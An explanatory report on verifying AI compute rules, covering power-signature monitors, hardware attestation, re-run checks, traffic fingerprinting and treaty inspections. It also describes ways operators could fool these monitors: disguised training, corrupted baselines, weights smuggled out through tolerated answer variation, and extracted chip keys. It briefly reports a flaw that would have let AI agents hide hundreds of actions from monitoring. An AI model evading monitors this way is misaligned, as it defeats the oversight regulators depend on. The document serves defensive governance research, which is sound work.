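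Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, including 421 runs of disguised training. Over five rounds, they invented disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. Before retraining, it missed some disguises almost completely. Afterwards it recognised every disguise it had been trained on, so the important test is how it handled new ones. It did worst on disguises designed with full knowledge of how an earlier classifier worked. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it even when the disguise was new. This matters more than the single-chip results because no one can train a frontier model on a single chip.

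Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. They tested four ways of disguising training, all of which slowed it, by 28% to 69%. The fourth was difficult to detect, but they raised detection to at least 98% by adding a rule for spotting the dip in the sensor reading during the optimiser update.

In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, a meter on the power supply to the whole building needs to take only two readings a second. The pace of training drifts as chips overheat or networks become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Their method, borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research, tracks the frequency as it changes.

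At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an honest data centre would set off about three false alarms a day. Combining the evidence over a day cut false alarms to about one per thousand days and still exposed at least 87% of the runs that used the most effective disguise. That disguise made learning less efficient, though it did not slow the chips. In a trial with a very small model, the developer needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. Nobody has yet repeated the detection test on a real data centre's power supply.

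The methods in these studies also differ in whose training they can detect. A cloud customer normally can't change the readings a provider takes from a chip, so Rahman and Tajdari's method suits a provider checking its customers. But a provider that wanted to hide training could falsify those readings before a regulator received them. The regulator would need its own sensor or readings that the hardware protects from tampering.

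### A monitor fitted only to permitted work

In November 2026 Kimpson tested an approach that needs no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what a chip will do, an inspector records the chip's electrical current while it does that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current differs from the recording.

Kimpson put a current sensor on the power supply of one H200 and collected 23.4 hours of recordings, at about 200,000 readings a second. He counted reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle as permitted work. He divided the recordings into five-second windows and summarised each with 25 measurements of its shape and frequencies. He then fitted an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate each window from the rest. Unusual windows need fewer splits and get higher scores. He set the alarm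 threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of windows from further recordings of permitted work.

The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate day of recordings, Kimpson hid 188 scorable episodes of training among ordinary serving, some only five seconds long. The monitor raises an alarm when it flags three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, although an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

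An alarm means that the work was undeclared, not necessarily that it was training. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work, so an inspector would still have to find out what had happened.

The method depends on its baseline, the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the baseline, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This would be a nuisance, but the inspector would notice it. Failures that give no sign are more dangerous. When he used idle recordings to set the threshold but not to fit the model, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work.

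An operator could also corrupt the baseline by training while the inspector recorded it. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of recordings used to set the threshold made the monitor miss the hardest hidden run completely. The inspector would see no false alarms that might raise suspicion.

One precaution is to run some known training and check that the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the error with the idle recordings, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training. It would not have exposed the 90 seconds of corruption, after which the monitor still flagged more than 99% of open training and missed only hidden training. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the baseline recording and test the monitor with training that closely resembles permitted work. They also need recordings from several days, since a monitor with a short baseline from one day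 wrongly flagged 29% of the answer-generating windows from other days.

The experiment used one chip and a 168-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. The disguises did not adapt to the monitor. Kimpson measured the 99.9% detection rate on recordings he had also used while developing the method.

### False alarms from 10,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds rare. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each with its own sensor and the same false-alarm rate:

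10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour, or about 27,000 a day

If each took ten minutes to investigate, around 190 inspectors would have to be at work day and night.

The estimate is rough because it rests on a single alarm. Treating alarms as random events gives a 95% range of about 30 to 6,300 an hour. The one false alarm also occurred while the chip was idle, as it was for most of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson had less than half an hour of test recordings of the chip generating answers. These contained no false alarms, but a test that short cannot rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour per chip, or 63,000 an hour across a busy site.

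Inspectors could reduce the burden by looking for alarms that occur together. A rate of 1,100 an hour is fewer than 20 a minute. If false alarms on different chips are independent, 100 in the same minute would almost never happen by chance, but a hidden training run on 1,000 chips could easily cause that many. False alarms may not be independent, however, since a software update that changed how every chip served its users might set off thousands at once.

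### Training runs spread over several providers

A whole training run may go unreported even if every provider correctly recognises that the customer is training a model, as in the earlier example of a run of 10^26 operations that moved between four providers. The customer could also use all four at once.

Ordinary training is difficult to split between distant sites because the chips exchange corrections to the model's parameters after every step. For a model with 400 billion parameters, one full set of corrections in 16-bit numbers takes up 800 gigabytes. If each step lasted ten seconds, a site would have to send 640 gigabits a second.

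Low-communication training avoids this by letting each site take many steps alone before the sites combine their results. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their method, DiLoCo, running on eight groups of chips, matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In the example, this would reduce average traffic to about 1.3 gigabits a second. The experiments used models far smaller than frontier ones, so they do not show how much efficiency a frontier developer would lose.

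The loss would have to be enormous to protect the threshold. If p is the extra computing needed, as a fraction, and n is the number of providers, each one records:

FLOP per provider = (1 + p) × 10^26 ÷ n

If the run is split among four providers and splitting adds 25% to the computing required, each records 3.1 × 10^25. Even if splitting doubled the computing required, each would record 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. The customer would have to waste three-quarters of its computing before any of the four reached 10^26. The extra computing may discourage customers from splitting a run, but it doesn't help providers detect one that has been split.

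To find such a run, someone would have to combine the following records from all the providers:

- the customer's beneficial owners
- the number of chips and the dates of use
- each provider's classification of the work
- the total operations and the rate of use
- the size and timing of data transfers to other sites.

A training run that moves from one provider to the next would appear as consecutive rentals by the same owner, with a large transfer at each handover. A run at several sites at once would appear as overlapping rentals with regular transfers. If the sites in the example combined their results every 500 steps, each would send about 800 gigabytes every 83 minutes, or less if it compressed the data. Providers already meter the data entering and leaving their clusters, and sometimes bill for it. A customer making backups also sends large files on a schedule, so a match would justify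 only further questions.

Rahman and Tajdari point out that pooling providers' records fails if customers can disguise their training at each provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that classification becomes less accurate when training is distributed across providers. Power measurements may be less affected, because the chips within each site still have to synchronise after every step, which should preserve the rhythm of power use there. Pooled records would also miss any part of the run on the customer's own chips.

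### What usage data reveals about customers

A provider can learn commercially valuable things about a customer without reading its code. A reservation of 24,000 chips for 90 days suggests how large the customer's next model will be and when it might be ready. Some cloud firms sell competing models, so pooling providers' records would give this information to more rivals unless an independent body held the records. Providers already share some customer records with other companies, for purposes including fraud prevention and marketing. Heim and colleagues want terms of service to state clearly what usage data a provider collects, how it stores the data and how it may use them.

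Rahman and Tajdari call their nine chip readings privacy-preserving because they record only physical effects such as power and temperature. Faster sensors can be more intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the design and weights of AI models. Some have reconstructed users' text from which parts of a model were active.

Inspectors can limit this risk by taking readings no more often than they need to. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, and the simulated meter for a whole building needed only two a second. The provider could also analyse the readings on site, pass on only the result and delete the recording. But an auditor could not then check whether a customer the classifier had cleared was really training a model.

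## Hardware-signed records and re-run checks

If a cloud provider deletes its power readings, an auditor has only the provider's word for what the chips were doing. Under several proposals, the auditor would instead rely on records that the chips sign. Under others, the auditor would re-run parts of a declared job to check whether they give the declared results.

### What a chip signs

Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement of the software it has loaded, takes five steps:

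1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and publishes a matching public key. The chip signs messages with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.
2. When the chip starts, it calculates a hash of its system software. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash.
3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
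4. The chip signs a report containing the hash and the random number.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the number, then compares the hash with the one it expects from approved software.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing a report that the chip signed before the operator changed the software. If every step succeeds, and nobody has stolen the key, the verifier knows that this chip had loaded this software when it replied.

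The operator could still load different software an hour later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests either a counter inside the chip that goes up whenever the chip runs without approved software, or repeating the request at random times. Many chips also have secure boot, which allows only software approved by the chip's designer to start, but owners can often switch it off. Rival governments would need to agree on who approves the software, since China is unlikely to leave that to Nvidia.

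The signature does not show what a job is for. The same training software can produce a translation model or one that writes malicious code, depending on the data, and its hash would be identical in both cases. The signature also does not cover other chips, so a provider with 10,000 chips could supply valid reports from 9,000 of them and run an undeclared job on the rest.

Chip designers developed these features mainly for security. In confidential computing, the hardware keeps a customer's data encrypted so that the cloud firm cannot read it, and signs the result to show which program produced it. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore had built or announced versions by July 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing the model or the test questions.

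### When the operator owns the building

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken the security features of current chips. A customer who rents chips over a network does not have that access, so signed reports can help an honest provider check its customers. But a provider vouching for itself can open its own servers at any time and practise attacks on spare chips. If it extracted a chip's key, it could sign reports for software the chip had never loaded.

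A government that relied on signed reports would therefore also need cameras, seals or surprise inspections to detect tampering. It would still need inspectors, though the reports would leave them less to check.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are robust enough. The same chip does the work and produces the evidence, so improving its security may slow it or delay its release. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

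### From signed reports to workload certificates

A workload certificate is a signed record of a job, not of the software a chip loaded at start-up. In the design by Baker et al., the certificate for a training run would confirm that particular code and data produced a particular model. The operator could keep the code, data and model secret, because the certificate needs only their hashes.

Before the job starts, the operator declares whether it is training or serving, and which parts of memory will hold the model's weights and the data. The approved system software then checks the declaration while the job runs. It can look for the chips repeatedly combining their corrections to the weights, as they do during training. Examining what leaves the cluster is not enough, because an operator could declare that it was serving a model and hide newly trained weights in ordinary-looking output.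 Recognising weights or data that an operator has disguised is still an unsolved problem.

The operator might also withhold a certificate. To prevent this, each chip could keep a count of its certificates that only goes up. If the count is 412 and the operator hands over 411 certificates, the verifier knows one is missing. Chips could also slow down unless the verifier confirms it has received their certificates.

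An operator could also run the undeclared work on chips that keep no records and connect them to chips that do. To prevent this, chips would have to check one another's credentials before exchanging data.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this work to a separate "guarantee processor". The design, known as FlexHEG, puts the processor and an AI chip together in a tamper-proof enclosure, and all data entering or leaving the chip passes through the processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its keys, and it could also be set to destroy the AI chip.

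Guarantee processors could combine their records into one statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, without revealing the exact figure. This might solve the problem of a customer moving a training run between four providers. If the processors signed a running total and attached it to the partly trained model, the fourth provider would see that the model had already used 7.5 × 10^25 operations. All four providers would need these devices, and the rules would have to forbid further training of a model with no signed history.

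FlexHEG could also enforce rules. For example, the device might require a software update every three months and stop the AI chip if the owner did not install it. Whoever controls the updates could then shut down other people's data centres, so the proposal allows for a group of states to control them jointly. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but accept that early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules.

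### Accounting for every chip-hour

A pile of valid certificates does not show that the chips did nothing else. Compute accounting tests this by comparing the declared work with everything the known chips could have done. Suppose a small site has 1,000 chips and submits these figures for 30 days:

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total capacity (1,000 chips × 720 hours) | 720,000 |
| Declared training run | 400,000 |
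| Declared serving | 200,000 |
| Idle | 90,000 |
| Remainder | 30,000 |

Hours reported as idle need evidence too, or the operator could hide work in them. A power meter would usually be enough, because an idle chip draws much less current than a busy one.

The remainder of 30,000 chip-hours is about 4% of capacity. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, it comes to 4.3 × 10^22 operations, less than 0.5% of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, and a verifier could reasonably ignore it. The largest sites need the most accurate accounts, because the same percentage left over for a whole year at a site with 100,000 chips would be 5.3 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold.

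An operator can also exaggerate how long a declared job took. If the chips sign a record of the hours each job used, the verifier can compare the two. Without such records, Baker and colleagues suggest crediting the operator only with the hours that an efficient operator would have needed:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × highest plausible utilisation)

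Suppose the site declares that it trained a model with 16 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (1.6 × 10^10) × (6 × 10^12), or 5.76 × 10^23 operations. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. If the highest plausible utilisation is 50%, the verifier credits the operator with:

5.76 × 10^23 ÷ (3.6 × 10^18 × 0.5) = 320,000 chip-hours

The operator declared 400,000, which leaves another 80,000 unexplained and raises the remainder to 110,000, or 15% of capacity. An honest operator running at 40% utilisation would show the same gap. Utilisation can range from under 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and code quality, so the two sides could easily disagree about what is plausible.

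The sum also fails if the declared work never took place. An operator could use 30,000 chip-hours for secret training and declare them as a weather simulation.

### Repeating random pieces of a run

The verifier can try to expose an invented job by repeating part of it. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that governments use this method to check compliance with rules on AI training, building on earlier work on "proof of learning". The operator saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights, at regular intervals. The checkpoints, code, settings and training data together form a transcript of the run.

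The operator first gives the verifier a hash of every part of the transcript, which commits the operator to the contents without revealing them. The verifier then chooses some parts at random. For each one, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the declared training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the operator edits a part after learning that the verifier has chosen it, the part no longer matches its hash.

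Suppose a fraction f of the pieces are false and the verifier checks k of them. Each check has a probability of 1 − f of landing on an honest piece, so all k checks miss the false ones with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit in California, gives the results for other sample sizes:

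| Pieces checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The formula does not include the total number of pieces, so 300 checks work as well for a billion pieces as for a hundred thousand. In Gujarat, the colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' pollution readings. A verifier of AI training could repeat a far smaller share of the work, because an operator hiding a large run would have to falsify many pieces.

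Compute accounting forces an operator to falsify records if it wants to hide computing. Over a year, a site with 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations at 40% utilisation. Hiding 10^25 operations would take 0.8% of this capacity. If the operator left those chip-hours out of its declaration, they would add to the capacity left unaccounted for. If it covered them with false records, re-running 300 randomly chosen pieces of the recorded work would have a 91% chance of finding a false one, assuming every piece represents the same amount of computing and a re-run always exposes a false piece.

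### Transcripts that pass the test

A re-run will not expose every false transcript. An operator could join parts of two training runs and present them as one. Every piece would reproduce correctly except the one containing the join. If the transcript had 10,000 pieces, 300 random checks would have only a 3% chance of including that piece. Baker and colleagues recommend also running a test that needs little compute on every piece, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

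The operator could also write code that appears to train a model but copies in weights prepared earlier and hidden in the data. A re-run would reproduce the result exactly. To make this harder, the verifier could require random starting weights and a random data order that the operator cannot influence. It could also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data, as models normally do.

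Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and a fixed random order does not suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates new data during training. Baker and his co-authors note that the defences counter known tricks and cannot rule out new ones.

### Why an honest run may not repeat exactly

The same formula gives the chance of a false alarm. If one in 1,000 of an honest operator's pieces fails to repeat, a verifier checking 300 pieces has a 26% chance of finding at least one apparent violation.

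An honestly reported piece of training can fail a re-run check because chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the result to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. An AI chip divides long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of addition can depend on the model of chip, the software and how many users' requests the chip is handling together.

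A verifier can allow for small differences between the original results and the re-run, or try to eliminate them. In some small training experiments, the random variation was much smaller than the discrepancies caused by cheating, so a tolerance worked. But an operator can exploit any tolerance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that an operator serving a model on 200,000 chips could smuggle out about 40 megabits a second by choosing among answers that all pass the check. At that rate, the operator could smuggle out the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model in less than two days. This is a worst case, in which the chips are fully busy and the operator controls every answer.

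Exact repetition would remove this opportunity, and Cankaya argues that it is possible if the operator records the chip model, the weights, the software versions, how the model was divided among chips, and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a model is serving users. Cankaya has written software that exactly reproduces a chip's rounding for a model with 4 billion parameters. With it, the verifier would not need the same chips as the operator, but the software is not yet efficient.

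### A place to repeat the work

The operator will not send its weights and customers' messages to a rival government, and the verifier cannot trust a re-run on the operator's own machines. Baker and colleagues therefore propose doing the re-run on a small "trusted cluster". The verifier supplies, secures and runs the chips, while the operator controls what information leaves the cluster. The operator can easily inspect a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", and such an answer can carry little secret information.

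Cankaya thinks rival states will never be able to trust the same advanced chip. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would accept, and he says they have succeeded only with extremely simple devices. His design therefore uses at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The clusters all receive the same data and perform the same check, and a result leaves the room only if their results match.

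Even this arrangement can leak information, because a cluster rigged to disagree with the others could send its owner one bit, a yes or no. The two sides would have to decide in advance how many faults to tolerate.

The clusters need fast AI chips, which no one can fully inspect. Each party would use a much simpler computer to manage its own fast chips. The simple computer sends the chips the inputs but not the result that the operator declared, then compares their output with that result itself. A compromised chip therefore lacks the information it would need to fake a matching answer.

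### Fingerprinting all the traffic

A verifier also needs a record that the operator cannot invent afterwards. The *Fingerprinting* paper, whose lead author was Cankaya, describes a design in which all data entering or leaving a cluster passes through a gateway. The gateway hashes the data and sends the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the originals. The verifier can later pick a hash and require the operator to produce the matching data for a re-run.

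Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. A simple optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the gateway sends to the verifier. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that no secrets are leaving with them. Other parts of the gateway hold data briefly and release it on a fixed schedule, so the operator cannot send a coded message by varying the timing. The operator could also hide a message in the technical labels on each data packet, such as port numbers, so the gateway replaces these with random values that both sides help to generate.

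The authors calculate what this would involve for 100,000 chips serving a model to the public:

| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Data leaving the cluster | 40 gigabytes a second |
| Hashes the verifier stores | 200 petabytes a year |
| Data the operator stores | 1,260 petabytes a year |
| Hard drives for the operator | About €22.5 million, under 1% of the data centre's cost |

They call these figures an upper limit because the figures are based on a separate hash for every token. Hashing each token separately would also be insecure, because a model has only about 200,000 possible tokens and the verifier could calculate a hash for each and read the customers' answers. Hashing 100 packets of data at a time would prevent this and cut the verifier's storage to 2 petabytes.

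The only test so far is a computer simulation that handled 39 megabits a second, about one eight-thousandth of the traffic in the estimate. Existing network equipment can perform some of the gateway's tasks much faster, but nobody has combined them in a working gateway and tested it against attackers.

The gateway makes it difficult to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it does not prevent the work itself. An operator might need only a short answer from a secret model, and could send it out by faking equipment failures. The paper estimates that this method could carry about 1,000 bits a day from 200,000 chips, which is far too slow for a model's weights but enough for a couple of sentences.

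Cankaya's overview adds a way to look for a secret model inside the cluster. The verifier fills the chips' memory with random data and asks for random parts of it back. A chip holding a hidden model would not have room for all the random data, so it would have to fetch some from elsewhere and might answer too late. Filling the fast memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and clearing their built-in storage drives would take hours. The cluster's work would have to stop during each check.

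Training is harder to monitor this way than serving, because most of its traffic stays inside the cluster. The verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or tap its fastest internal connections, and engineers are still studying whether either is possible at reasonable cost.

### Proofs that need no trusted room

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method that lets a verifier check that a calculation gave a stated result without seeing the private data. An operator could use one to prove that its declared code and data had produced a particular model, so the verifier would not need a trusted cluster.

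The best figures in Cankaya's overview are for models that have already been trained. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. The forward pass needs about 5.3 × 10^13 operations, which an A100 could perform in under half a second at 40% utilisation, so the proof took nearly 2,000 times as long as the pass would take.

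Proving only a random sample of answers makes the computation more manageable. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips at a site with 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a model of that size. If no proof failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's answers broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, he estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 chips. This assumes that the computation needed keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests, which went no higher than 13 billion parameters.

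A proof of training would also have to cover the backward pass and the optimiser update. Suppose such a proof took three times as much chip time per token, and that this time grew with model size at the same slow rate. For a model with 400 billion parameters, proving one training step on 10 million tokens would take about two chip-years, and proving 300 randomly chosen steps would take about 600. The example run given earlier used 24,000 chips for 90 days, or about 5,900 chip-years, so the proofs would add roughly a tenth to the computing, and more if the run used faster chips than the A100. This rough extrapolation suggests that proving samples of a run would become practical for an operator long before proving all of it.

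These proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded decimals. Making a proof match a chip's rounding exactly is another open problem. Even a perfect proof would not show that the operator did nothing else, so the verifier would still need compute accounting.

### What exists and what is still on paper

| Method | Built or tested | Still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | Available in some AI chips | Protection against an operator with physical access |
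| Workload certificates | A limited open-source version | Complete records that an operator cannot withhold |
| FlexHEG | Related security features in existing chips | The guarantee processor and its enclosure |
| Re-running | Small training experiments; exact repetition for a 4-billion-parameter model | Checks on a frontier training run |
| Traffic fingerprinting | Network taps in other industries; a slow simulation | The gateway and the trusted clusters |
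| Zero-knowledge proofs | Single passes by a 13-billion-parameter model | Proofs for frontier models and their training |

Other industries already use some of the necessary equipment. Deutsche Börse, which operates Frankfurt's stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp trading data. Cankaya wants a system that engineers could add to existing AI data centres within months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%.

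Installation would still be a large job. Baker and colleagues expect that precise accounts could require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and fitting millions of them. One per server rack would be much cheaper but leave more room for undeclared work.

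## Claims that attestation cannot establish

An honest compute provider can attest that a customer used 20 million chip-hours last quarter, and its records will support the claim. Governments that want to limit AI development also need to know that a developer did not train a model, that nobody else trained one in secret, that another country's providers told the truth, and that any training run that went ahead was safe.

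### "This developer did not train"

Google, Meta and xAI train models on chips in their own data centres. If Google signed a statement that it had trained no model above a compute threshold last year, it would be vouching for itself. Unlike a cloud customer, it could also alter every record of what the chips did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, US and UK approaches to frontier AI have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None of the three set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

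Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A provider that has invested in its customer still keeps records the customer can't change, but it has a strong reason to overlook what they show. Suppose a provider owns 10% of a developer worth $500 billion and rents it the 69 million chip-hours needed for a training run of 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent is $138 million. If the provider reports the run as a violation and the developer's value falls by 5%, the provider's stake loses $2.5 billion, about 18 times the rent.

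The best response is to let outside inspectors into the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and read their own power meters.

Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. A group could still serve a finished model to users, because text takes up little data, but it could not efficiently join a larger training run. At 10 megabits a second, sending the 800 gigabytes of corrections from one training step of a 400-billion-parameter model would take more than a week. The same connection could carry about 300,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes each.

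The 128 chips could still train a model by themselves. At 40% utilisation they would perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year, less than a fifth of the EU AI Act's threshold. The operator might compress the corrections or send them less often, so inspectors would have to tighten the limit as methods improve. Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had installed a faster cable.

Outsiders have already worked inside a frontier developer. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but had an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. The researchers found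 several vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

The pilot's evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what the company removed. The pilot examined monitoring software and did not test whether a visitor would notice undeclared training, but it found faults that no power meter could have detected. Under the same agreement, an inspector who found an undeclared training run might have been unable to tell anyone outside the company, so a resident inspector would need better terms.

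### "Nobody trained elsewhere"

Even an honest provider can vouch only for its own chips. A developer could train elsewhere, using an undeclared site, smuggled chips or chips made outside the regime, much as oil sellers turned to the shadow fleet. Compute accounting would miss this training if the verifier didn't know about the chips.

The alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme involved about 33,000 chips, if its $2.5 billion of servers cost $75,000 per chip. That is roughly the number needed to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Bloomberg found a discrepancy of similar size at Megaspeed, which had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw. Neither case proves that anyone trained a model in secret or shows what share of the world's chips is unaccounted for.

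Even a small share of unseen chips could be enough for a large training run. A registry that accounted for 99% of the roughly four million data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023 would miss 40,000. If these were all as powerful as an H100, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 72 days.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so the supply chain is easier to watch. A hidden building may be hard to find, and distributed training lets many small sites work as one. Governments would first establish where the chips are, either by monitoring the factories or by combining companies' declarations with inspections. Cameras, or devices on the chips, would then show whether any had moved.

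Timing a chip's replies to servers around the world can help to prove its location. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server sends the chip a fresh random number and gets a signed reply four milliseconds later, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. If the operator extracts the chip's secret key, however, it can put the key in another machine near the server and move the chip anywhere.

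These methods would leave gaps for years. A registry can't cover chips from a factory in a country that has refused to join. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that built-in meters that count a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to reach enough chips. If the work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The paper warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated in a few companies for much longer than that.

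Satellites and electricity records offer a second way to find hidden sites. Infrared images can show the heat from a data centre. An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so a site with 32,000 of them would draw about 42 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from the grid operator. But an evader that took a year over the same training run instead of 90 days would need only 8,000 chips, drawing about 10 megawatts, and could spread them among several towns. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images a useful supplement to their main methods, but less robust.

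A secret project also needs staff, and any of them might talk. If each of 200 people independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. An organiser would keep the team small and pick people unlikely to report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start soon, but say it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

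### "Our state's provider complied"

Under ordinary regulation, a provider that lies risks a penalty from its own government. If that government is secretly breaking a treaty, it may order the provider to lie and punish anyone who tells the truth. The provider's reputation, engineers and careful customer records then give little assurance that its attestation is true, because the state can direct its staff. Auditors from the same country would face the same pressure.

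Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states will be the ones trying to cheat. Baker et al. (2025) set a similar standard, under which a method must work even against a state determined to conceal a violation. They propose six largely independent layers of verification:

| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records made by the chips | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved security problems |
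| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | Both sides must vet the devices |
| Sensors | Power use, checked against declared work | New sensors and probably trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Accomplices who lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries can't easily check it |

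None of these six layers depends on believing the provider's signature. Each might work alone if fully developed, and the combination should be stronger. If each layer had a 40% chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95%.

The six layers may not fail independently. A state that staffed its secret project with loyal military officers would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If the six layers amounted to only two independent ones, the chance of detection would fall to 64%. The technical layers are also unfinished, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent them until engineers make substantial progress. Until then, detection would depend heavily on staff and spies.

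A treaty can also attach consequences to refusing an inspection. A state that turns inspectors away may prevent anyone from finding a secret training run. Baker and colleagues suggest following nuclear non-proliferation practice, by presuming that the state has something to hide or by treating the refusal itself as a violation. Inspectors then wouldn't always have to prove what happened inside. Similarly, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that governments should settle for devices that reliably show signs of tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, rather than demand devices that no state could break into.

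I think intelligence agencies would matter most early on, since a government can use its own without the other side's permission.

An agency that finds a secret site may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source, and other governments would then have to trust the agency without seeing the evidence.

### "The run was safe"

A count of operations measures the size of a training job. Baker and colleagues point out that even firm proof that a model was trained with fewer operations than a set limit does not establish whether the limit addresses the danger that worried governments.

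Better algorithms weaken the link between size and danger. Suppose they halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would then need, after t years:

10^26 ÷ 2^t

After 3.3 years, a developer could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with only 10^25. The largest training runs also keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more of them over time while missing smaller runs that produce models as capable as today's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 operations, which would cover fewer developers but miss more of these smaller runs.

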